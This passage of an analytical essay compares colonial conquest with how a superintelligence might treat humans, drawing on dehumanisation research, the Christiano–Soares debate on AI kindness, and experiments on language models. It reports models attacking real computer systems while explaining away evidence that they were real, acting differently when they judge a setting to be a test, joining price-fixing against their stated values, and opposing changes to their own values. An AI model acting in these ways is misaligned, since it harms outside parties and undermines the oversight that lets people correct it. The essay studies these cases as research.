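| 101 | People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that kill them (−0.34) | No clear link for strikes that kill ISIS terrorists (0.11) |
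| 363 | Willingness to break a stranger's thumb for $2 million, from 1 to 7: 4.64 if he was just "a man", 3.90 if he had a name and a personality | Willingness if he recruited poor young women into prostitution: 4.04 and 4.13 |
| 352 | Imagining pricking a stranger's finger for $10 lowered the humanity people saw in him, from 4.46 to 3.91 | Imagining it as a punishment raised it slightly, from 3.78 to 3.98 |
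| 362 | The same with a sleeping stranger: no clear change | Imagining a punishment raised it from 2.98 to 3.60 |

The proposed explanation is that a punisher wants a victim who can deserve the pain and understand the reason for it, while someone who harms for gain would rather not think about the victim's mind.

The thumb experiment is the only one in which the researchers changed how human the victim seemed and then measured willingness to hurt him. The difference it found between gain and punishment fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.086). The pinprick experiment gives firmer evidence, but of the reverse effect, in which people who imagined hurting someone for money then saw him as less human. Dehumanisation may therefore often be an excuse people find after deciding what they want. That would fit settlers who wanted a valley and then found reasons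 to despise its inhabitants.

The restraint was also partial. Even when the stranger had a name, ambitions and insecurities, the average answer to the $2 million offer was close to the middle of the scale. Participants earned 25 cents for answering hypothetical questions, so we can't infer from their answers what anyone would do in a real colony. But the answers suggest that recognising someone as a person makes harm less likely without ruling it out when the reward is large.

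### Did perpetrators see their victims as less than human?

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanisation explains much. Propagandists often compare their targets to rats or lice, but Over points out in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019) that the same texts are full of words that make sense only for humans. Nazi writers called Jews parasites, but also swindlers, traitors and murderers. Perpetrators also humiliate their victims in ways that would be pointless with an animal.

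She argues that being seen as human can put a group in danger, because spite and cunning are human qualities, and people who see them in a group may decide it is a threat. Being seen as less than human doesn't always lead to harm. Parents don't think babies have complex thoughts, yet they look after them devotedly, and people give large sums to protect pandas.

Over goes too far when she cites Rai's experiments as showing that thinking about a target's mind increases morally motivated violence. In the thumb experiment, describing the man as a person made almost no difference to people's willingness to punish him. The experiments do show that imagining a deserved punishment can make people see more of a mind in the person they punish.

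A separate set of experiments supports Over on punishment. Participants read about fictitious violent criminals, rated their characters and chose how harshly to punish them. The main result is in the paper's title, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), who defend the dehumanization hypothesis, called the target of Over's critique a "straw man" in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* and said that she had ignored much of the evidence.

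The largest test so far supports the defenders, at least for blatant dehumanisation. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 sets of results from about 128,000 people to test whether dehumanisation differs from dislike. Dehumanisation still predicted support for violence after controlling for dislike (a standardised coefficient of 0.30), while dislike added almost nothing after controlling for dehumanisation (0.04).

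Most of that evidence came from three rich Western countries and used mild measures of dislike. So the same team surveyed 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India, and asked about anger, hatred and contempt as well. Dehumanisation predicted support for killing or war crimes in every group. The researchers then asked 1,180 people who had given the other side a low rating for humanity whether they meant it literally, and 59% said they did.

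In an experiment with 753 Americans, some read an article and watched videos in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine. These participants rated the soldiers as more human and were less willing to support war crimes against them. The experiment measured support for violence but did not test whether people would act less violently.

Part of the disagreement comes from the two sides using "dehumanisation" to mean different things. Landry and his co-authors mean openly saying that a group is less than human. Rai and Over mostly discuss whether people recognise that a group can think and feel.

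People can also deny some of a group's mental abilities while exaggerating others. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words about mental states in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In passages about Jews, words for feelings such as pain and enjoyment became less common in the years before the mass killings began in 1941, and words for planning and intention became more common afterwards. The trends are uncertain because the archive has usable text for only 58 of the 210 months. But they fit both sides of the argument, because the propagandists depicted Jews as scheming people with little capacity to feel.

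### An agent with neither impulse

In Rai's account, dehumanisation makes people indifferent to suffering. A superintelligence that gave human welfare no weight would already be indifferent, so it would not need to dehumanise people before harming them for gain. In people, noticing that a creature can feel seems to encourage some concern for it. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports a similar effect on people's willingness to harm animals for gain, though the evidence is weak. A superintelligence might understand human minds perfectly well without developing that concern.

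On the other hand, such an AI would have no wish to punish or humiliate. In 1919, after a crowd in Amritsar attacked a missionary, the British general Reginald Dyer made Indians who used the street where it happened crawl along it. This is moral violence in Rai's sense, and it requires a victim who can feel shame. An AI with no sense of honour would have no reason of its own to give such an order.

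A superintelligence might still use terror as a tool. Dyer's troops had already killed hundreds of people at a gathering in the same city, and he told an inquiry that he had wanted to make an impression on the whole of the Punjab. A calculating ruler who expected resistance could make the same decision without anger. A more powerful AI would be less likely to do this, because a ruler that nobody can resist doesn't need to frighten people.

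So a superintelligence without either impulse should commit fewer cruelties for their own sake but have no inhibition against harming people for gain. Whether people would be better off as a result depends on which kind of harm did more damage in the colonies. Revenge and contempt produced some of the worst atrocities. But hunger, forced labour, the loss of land and epidemics that colonial rule made worse probably killed far more people, and most of that harm was done for gain or was a side effect of pursuing it. If so, the colonial record is closer to a best case for the number of deaths under a superintelligence, and to a worst case for the deliberate torment survivors would face.

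### Whether an AI might keep a little kindness

All this assumes an AI with no concern for people at all. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that is a much stronger assumption than it looks. He has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But in an online exchange with Soares, he objected to the confident prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

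Christiano defines kindness as caring, even very slightly, about what weaker creatures want. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on them. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He argues that even a trillionth of an AI's resources could be enough to leave people well off.

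How much a trillionth of an AI's resources could do for humans depends on what the AI controls. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much energy as humanity uses now. But it is only about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so leaving the planet alone would take more than a trillionth. A billionth would be enough. Christiano similarly accepts that an AI devoting a trillionth to humans might destroy their bodies and keep only a record of their minds, but he doesn't think people would have to die if it devoted a billionth.

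He gives several reasons for thinking that a little kindness is fairly likely:

- Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, and they have at least that much of it.
- The more varied a mind's preferences are, the more chances there are that a tiny part of them will be kind.
- Such a small concern costs almost nothing, so neither evolution nor training would select strongly against it.
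- Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as human evolution was.

Researchers need experiments to find out whether current language models show anything like kindness. Christiano claims only that the chance should not be close to zero.

Yudkowsky thinks the chance of kindness is close to zero for AI systems trained as they are now. In his view, human kindness depended on many accidents. Early humans needed to exchange favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of who had helped them, and they used their own feelings to predict what other people would do. Some aliens might have a similar history, but a machine would not.

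Christiano replied that the list counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten separate causes each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some kindness-producing features of their own, and extreme results in either direction would be less likely than if kindness had depended on one accident. This is a good reply if many kinds of mind could have such causes, but it is weaker if most of them depend on being a social animal that raises children and needs friends.

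Even when training gives an AI a value, that value may differ slightly from the one intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because those helped their ancestors survive, and that taste now leads people to eat ice cream. Similarly, training an AI to please people might leave it wanting something that only resembled their welfare.

Soares made a related objection, that there are many ways to satisfy a preference. He agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in exactly the right way, those now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But an AI could instead grant everyone's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. He asked what it would do with a baby, and whether it would make the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed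 that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted.

Christiano thought this made kindness look harder than it is. He argued that an ordinary person who saw that the creatures they were trying to help hated the help would try something else. He added that respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives. Soares made a small concession, allowing that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and change them to suit itself, and put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

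Others in the debate questioned what the comparison assumed about humans. One wrote that human kindness depends on whom people count as part of their group, and that outsiders have often received none. Another pointed out that humans spend far more on using animals than on helping them. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, even though animal charities exist. On Christiano's measure humans are clearly kind to chickens, but this doesn't help most chickens, because people also want to eat them.

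Others doubted that a small concern for people would last. If many AI systems competed for resources, those that devoted nothing to people might crowd out the rest. Christiano says that giving up one part in a trillion of its resources would be a very slight handicap for an AI. But leaving Earth alone would mean giving up a much larger share at the start, when Earth was most of what the AI had. A patient AI could accept a slower start in return for later gains from other planets, but an AI racing its rivals might not.

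### Concern that existed and lost

Colonial history includes a good deal of concern for Indigenous people. Some Europeans may have felt warmly towards them and still believed that they lacked the "rational soul" of a full human, as Landry and Ghezae's team notes. Others insisted that Indigenous people were their equals, and Spanish scholars debated the question at Valladolid in 1550. Spain's New Laws and the humanitarian campaigns in Britain were serious attempts to act on such views. The usual problem was that other people on the colonizing side cared more about something else.

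Tasmania, the case Wells chose, had a governor with humanitarian sympathies. George Arthur had tried to protect enslaved people in his previous post in Central America. In Tasmania he put up painted boards showing that the law would hang settlers and Aboriginal people alike for killing one another. But he kept granting land to sheep farmers. As the fighting spread he declared martial law, and in 1830 he sent about 2,200 men across the island to drive the Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. Arthur later called it a fatal error that Britain had not made a treaty at the beginning.

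A missionary, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where he meant to protect them and make them Christians. Most of them died there, many from disease. Those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria in 1846, and the government closed the settlement the next year, when 47 were left. Robinson's project is close to what Soares fears from a slightly kind AI, because he wanted to help the Tasmanians and also to change them. The petition gives Christiano some support, since the authorities responded once people told them how the help was going, though most of the Tasmanians on the island had already died.

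Laws that treated the victims as human could also have limited effects. In 1838 a group of stockmen murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales. The colony tried the killers and hanged seven of them, which outraged many colonists. Killings on the frontier continued, and those responsible took more care to hide them.

Concern did sometimes win against large interests. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and borrowed £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate the slave owners. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. Even so, British voters and politicians accepted a cost of far more than a trillionth of their resources to help people most of them had never met.

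Most campaigners against slavery lived far from the plantations and didn't depend on them for a living, and their government could overrule the planters. The Flinders Island petitioners also wrote to someone with authority over the officials who controlled their lives. Colonised people could look for sympathisers within the conquering society because its millions of members wanted different things. A single superintelligence might have no sympathisers inside it and no authority above it. Any concern it had for humans would then have to outweigh its other goals without outside help.

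## What tests on AI systems show about the missing traits

The best-case and worst-case arguments both assume an AI without human psychology. Researchers can check part of that assumption on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, then tune them to follow instructions and give the kind of answers the developers want. Human writing is full of loyalty, contempt and sympathy, so a model could pick up any of them.

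### Us and them

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models write sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A separate program classed each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could continue the phrase without further prompting, 52 were more likely to write positive sentences after "We are", and 50 were more likely to write negative ones after "They are". Across those 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In web text written by people, the figures were 68% and 70%.

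Models tuned for conversation mostly showed less of this bias. The researchers also retrained some small older models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures rose to 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts before retraining one model, its bias stayed at about its original level or fell below it.

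Models absorb group feeling from text, and the amount depends on the text. But a model that continues "We are" is writing in the voice of whoever might have started that sentence, perhaps a company or a football club, so the test doesn't show that the model itself identifies with any group.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied choices instead of sentences, using a version of Tajfel's experiment with the Bristol schoolboys. Chen split eight agents, which are copies of a language model that act over many rounds, into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, the agents divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of decisions that differed in one respect at a time. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

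When agents could not keep any points for themselves, a group label alone produced strong favouritism. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear effect, the typical gap between the two groups was about 6 points out of 10. It fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. Ten rounds of shared history had a larger effect than the label, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

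Chen then replaced the real history with an invented one. When the agents read that both groups had shared equally, their favouritism almost disappeared. When they read that their own group had favoured outsiders, they favoured outsiders too. The newest models showed hardly any bias after playing the real rounds. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no bias. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of two hostile groups.

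This looks more like conformity than loyalty, and conformity can either restrain mistreatment or encourage it. An AI that copies the conduct around it would treat people fairly if those around it did. But settlers also learned from one another how to treat the people whose land they wanted, so conformity could spread mistreatment among them.

Models may treat people as a special case. In an experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents favoured their own group over other agents, but not over a group they were told was human. Developers may have trained this restraint into the models, and this result does not show how well it would hold under pressure.

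### A taste for machine prose

An AI could also disadvantage people without taking sides. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour the first option. They also asked 13 people to choose, to check whether the model-written text was simply better.

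| Item | Text by GPT-4: people chose it | Text by GPT-4: models chose it | Text by GPT-3.5: people chose it | Text by GPT-3.5: models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is very large, but 13 people make a weak comparison group and the models are now old. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the gap reflects prejudice. The models may favor a familiar style, and amateur product descriptions may be less polished.

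A re-analysis makes group loyalty look less likely. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, asked whether each model favoured its own writing beyond the general liking for machine prose. On products, a model chose its own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The data would probably have revealed a preference of 3.4 points or more. (Żatuchin also works at a company, Rankfor.AI.)

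The effect on people could still be serious. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang studied employers who use a model to screen applications. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their materials with the same AI system that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026). This study did find that models favoured their own output over other models', but less strongly and less consistently.

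The British in the Pacific similarly respected Māori fields as property but not Aboriginal hunting grounds, and they didn't have to hate anyone to do so. If AI systems decide more often who gets hired or whose goods sell, people could lose jobs or sales just because their work looks unfamiliar.

### Putting a price on lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models value. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

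From the answers they estimated a score for each outcome. They assumed that the score varies somewhat from one answer to the next, around an average *μ* and with a spread *σ*. The chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. That probability is one half when the averages are equal and close to 1 when the first is much higher. The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the cases sampled from the largest models.

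To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Equal scores mean equal value, and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life. The model's own wellbeing scored higher than that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems scored higher than that of some people. Mazeika and his co-authors note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

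The logarithm can make a modest preference look enormous. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the numbers of lives that match are in the ratio

*N*₁ / *N*₂ = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

If the gap between *b*₁ and *b*₂ were 1.15, for example, the ratio would be about 3 with an *a* of 1 and about 10 with an *a* of 0.5. A small *a* means that the model's score hardly rises with the number of people, so some of the exchange rate may reflect indifference to numbers. That would also be worrying, but it isn't the same as valuing one person as much as ten others.

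Two other results are more relevant to conquest. Most larger models disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. Larger models were also more opposed than smaller ones to future changes in their own values. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones. Mazeika and his co-authors say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

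Critics have since questioned what these scores mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted scores predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking, so the consistency is real, but the paper's subtitle refers to a gap between utility and behaviour. Mazeika's own data also suggest such a gap. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they picked their highest-scoring option only a little over 60% of the time.

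*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting it is deployed in. If the value it places on lives shifts in the same way, the model has no single exchange rate, and a figure for GPT-4o describes its answers to one way of asking. People's answers also depend on how a question is asked, but few people would rank whole countries differently depending on where they were working.

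### Sharing, cooperating and escalating

When language models play economic games, they are usually nicer than people. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such experiments, the models were fairer than humans, more cooperative, or closer to what game theory recommends.

The standard test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% of the time when partners kept changing. Qwen, a Chinese model, cooperated in every round. Google's Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, the largest drop of any model. Microsoft's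 Phi cooperated less often than Qwen or Gemma, but more with changing partners (50%) than with fixed ones (28%).

People cooperated when they would have to deal with the same partner again. The colonial record has the same pattern, since Māori and Tlaxcalans got better terms while the newcomers still needed them. Most of the models seemed to cooperate even without that prospect. If this cooperation survived a large increase in power, it would be a better restraint than any conqueror had, but giving away points in a game is weak evidence that it would survive.

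*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models had become similar in how well they competed, but their willingness to cooperate still varied between developers and model generations.

Chen's experiment comes closer to the colonial situation, because one agent decides what the others get and they can't respond. Agents that had no history with the others kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, depending on the model. After ten rounds together, agents from all but two models kept at most 2.8. The agents' generosity towards powerless recipients depended largely on having already seen generosity. None of these games let a player take what another player needed to live.

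The results of war games are much more worrying. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then chose an action from a scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

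GPT-5.2 went that far in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne also cast the models as heads of rival superpowers in a contest that always produced a winner, and a person who launches missiles in a board game reveals little about how they would govern.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for single recommendations in 76 crisis scenarios involving real countries. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and no model chose a strike more than 1.9% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because his long game gave models many chances to escalate, but they make it harder to call the models warlike in general.

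The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and his co-authors put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. One explanation is that the models were partly predicting what North Korea would do, rather than expressing a wish of their own.

### Harm in pursuit of a task

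Models have now done real damage outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the real internet.

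Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was recklessness, a readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic tested for biased reasoning in the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5. It showed the results the model had seen during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. These copies, which had no task to finish, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

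This looks more like indifference to the outside organisations than malice towards them, though Anthropic doesn't use the word "indifference". Its nearest phrase, about another of the models, is "insufficient concern about real-world effects". A malicious system would have done harm that its task didn't call for, or tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt at concealment, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

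The behaviour wasn't complete indifference either. When Anthropic replayed the incident, Mythos 5 kept going despite stronger hints that the systems were real, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

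The model's excuses resemble what happened in the pinprick experiment by Rai and his colleagues, where people who imagined hurting a stranger for money then saw less humanity in him. An agent with no concern at all for outsiders would not need an excuse, so the excuses could be a sign of some inhibition that the model's reasoning had to get around. The model could also just be reproducing the way people write when they talk themselves into something. Anthropic looked for the cause in training and couldn't find a single one.

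Anthropic was judging its own models, and it had arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

### Human motives or a human manner

People who expect AI to acquire human motives through imitation can cite much of this evidence. To predict what a grieving or jealous person will write next, a model needs some grasp of grief and jealousy. Developers then reward it for behaving like a considerate person, and the easiest way to earn that reward may be to become something like one. On this view, models acquire empathy and prejudice together, as people do, and developers can strengthen one and weaken the other. Hu's results fit this view well, because bias rose and fell depending on the training text. The view is also one of Christiano's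 reasons for expecting a little kindness in AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's humanlike manner is weak evidence of what a far stronger system would pursue. A system can predict people without being like them, just as a sober actor can play a drunk. A model trained on the writing of both nurses and murderers has to predict both, so its training doesn't single out the nurses' motives. Tuning then rewards kind-looking answers, which many different sets of goals could produce.

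Some of the evidence supports them. The models could not have copied their strong preference for machine-written product descriptions from people's tastes if the 13 human judges were at all typical. Models can also act against the values they state. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but later found reasons to take part in it during a business simulation.

People also act against their stated beliefs. Spanish officials who believed in the Crown's protective laws still let colonists ignore them. So a gap between words and conduct can't show that an AI's motives are alien, and the same behaviour often fits both a human-like motive and a merely human-like manner. To tell these apart, researchers would need situations in which the two lead to different actions and training hasn't already taught the model what to do. The Anthropic incidents are close to that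 because nobody had planned them. In those incidents, the considerate manner mostly held when the evidence was clear but failed when it left room for doubt.

Whether any feeling lies behind a present system's learned rule against harming people may matter less than it seems, because the rule can protect people either way as long as it governs what the system does. The question matters much more for a superintelligence, which might gain its abilities largely through training that rewards results instead of resemblance to human writing. Nobody knows how much humanlike behavior would survive that training.

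### Why good behaviour now is weak evidence about later

The models in these experiments were weaker than the people testing them, who could retrain them or switch them off. Conquerors were often polite while they were weaker. Cortés entered Tenochtitlán as a guest, and British settlers in New Zealand bought land while Māori could still drive them out. Their conduct at that stage was a poor guide to what they did later. The same problem can arise even if an AI isn't planning anything, because its habit of deferring to people may never have been tested when it could gain by refusing and people couldn't stop it.

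A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models in it. The newer models did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result doesn't show how they would act in a real network. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling a simulation from a real network.

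Bad results are more informative than good ones. If a model does harm in pursuit of a task, then current training can produce such a system. Equal sharing of points in a game is weaker evidence, because the model may not share in other settings and its developers may have trained it on similar games. Anthropic tested its models before release, but the tests did not reveal misalignment this severe.

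## How much the record bears on orthogonality

Tests on present-day models can't settle whether a far more capable system would be kinder, so people also look to history. Some treat colonial conquest as proof that intelligence doesn't bring kindness. Others point out that the conquerors' descendants came to condemn the conquests, and hope a superintelligence would reach the same view much sooner. Both groups are arguing about the orthogonality thesis, but often about different versions of it.

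### Possible and likely

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", but he claims only that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain as everyone does, except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly, and so be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting his actions.

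Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but hard to build. An engineer who knew how to make a superintelligence might not know how to make one that respected people.

All of this concerns what is possible. Most arguments about AI depend on what is likely, and there people make one of two opposite claims:

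- Capable minds tend in practice to become benevolent.
- Capable minds tend in practice not to become benevolent.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would still be true if 99 superintelligences out of 100 turned out kind, as long as the unkind one could exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) carefully restates the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, which leaves open how likely it is to have that goal.

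Colonial history can't prove or refute the possibility claim. Refuting it would require showing that a certain goal and a certain level of intelligence can't go together, and no set of human examples could show that, because human minds are all very similar. Bostrom's example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains are nearly identical. The record can't prove the claim either, because it contains no superintelligence. It does prove that people of normal human intelligence can be brutally indifferent to strangers, but nobody in this debate denies that.

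*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the thesis on other grounds, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth. An organism learns what it needs to know to flourish, so its intelligence comes with values built in. This is a reasonable point about organisms, and it makes a highly intelligent machine that cares only about paperclips seem less natural. But it gives little reassurance about conquest, because the values it ties to intelligence are survival and growth, and the settlers who took land in Australia were pursuing both.

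### Better ships, not better brains

The record could still be evidence about what is likely if the conquerors had been more intelligent than the people they conquered. There is no good reason to think they were. They had ships, steel, guns, written records, immunity to diseases that killed their opponents, and, on Kokotajlo's account, experience of earlier conquests. A society can accumulate all of these without anyone in it becoming cleverer. Julián Garcés, the first bishop of Tlaxcala, even wrote to the pope in the 1530s that Indigenous Mexicans had greater intellectual abilities than Spaniards, according to Lillo Castañ (2024), in *La construcción historiográfica de la bula Sublimis Deus (1537)*. (Garcés was pleading their case, so he was hardly neutral.)

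A whole society is arguably a kind of agent, and a state with ocean navigation and a professional bureaucracy can solve problems that no individual could. In that sense sixteenth-century Spain was more capable than the Aztec empire, at least at fighting far from home, so the record has some bearing on how capable agents behave. But Spain's goals came from its people, who wanted what people elsewhere wanted, including wealth, rank and salvation. The two societies therefore differed greatly in capability but very little in goals, while the dispute about AI is over whether goals change with capability.

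### The argument from false beliefs

People who expect capable minds to become benevolent can make a better argument from the same history:

1. Conquerors acted on false beliefs, such as that the people they conquered couldn't reason or had no claim to their land.
2. Better knowledge corrected those beliefs.
3. Later generations, who knew better, condemned conquest and gave up most of the colonies.
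4. A superintelligence would hold few false beliefs, so it would condemn conquest too.

This is the strongest case for convergence that colonial history offers, since it accounts for both the cruelty and the later regret. Conquerors did hold many false beliefs, and most people today condemn what they did. But it is doubtful whether the false beliefs caused the conquests, and whether correcting them ended the practice.

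Spain is a good test case because its friars, lawyers and kings argued about the rights and humanity of Indigenous Americans during the conquests, early enough for moral correction to make a difference.

### What Spain knew, and what it did

Spanish concern for the conquered came before most of the conquests. Days before her death in 1504, Queen Isabella asked her heirs not to let anyone harm the inhabitants of the new lands or their property. *The Indian Cause in the Spanish Laws of the Indies* (Tyler, 1980) reprints this part of her will alongside the *Requerimiento*, or "requirement", which the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted between 1509 and 1513. Spanish commanders were supposed to read it aloud to people before attacking them. It stated that God had put Saint Peter in charge of the whole human race, that one of Peter's successors had given the listeners' land to the Spanish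 monarchs, and that if they refused to submit, the Spanish would make war on them and enslave them, and any deaths would be their own fault.

Tyler says one purpose of the notice was to relieve the Crown's conscience of responsibility. The theology in the text may have been sincere, but a conqueror who reads out a legal notice on his way to an attack has already decided what he wants. Correcting his belief would have removed his excuse but not his desire for gold and labour.

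The Crown's policy on slavery was also pulled in both directions. Lillo Castañ reports that the Council of the Indies, which governed Spanish America, banned the enslavement of Indigenous people in August 1530 and allowed it again in February 1534, with exceptions for women and for children under 14. Clergy in Mexico sent a Dominican friar, Bernardino de Minaya, to Spain to get the decision reversed. The council's president, also a Dominican, refused, and Minaya then took the case to Rome.

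He succeeded there. In June 1537 Pope Paul III issued a formal decree, *Sublimis Deus*, declaring that Indigenous Americans were "true men", able to receive the Christian faith, and that even those outside it "are not to be deprived of their liberty or the possession of their goods". He also accused some people of using the Indians' lack of Christian faith as a pretext to subjugate them like "brute beasts".

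The Spanish government resented Paul's interference and put pressure on him. According to John-Charles Duffy, one of the bull's English translators, it is unclear whether Paul ever formally revoked the bull, but he left it without force by revoking a related document that excommunicated anyone who enslaved Indigenous Americans. The US National Library of Medicine's *AD 1537* describes the bull as the policy of Spain's leaders, which conquistadors and colonists then broke.

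Five years later the Crown went further. Charles I, who was also the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, issued the New Laws after lobbying by Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once been a conquistador and had held Indigenous workers himself. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* includes these provisions:

- Nobody could enslave an Indian for any reason, including war or rebellion.
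- Courts had to free existing slaves unless the owner could show a lawful title.
- Anyone who took a free Indian to the pearl fisheries faced death, and if the remaining divers could not work without deaths, the fisheries had to close, because the king valued their lives "much more highly" than the profit.
- Officials could grant no new encomiendas (rights to the tribute and labour of particular communities), and existing ones returned to the Crown when the holder died.

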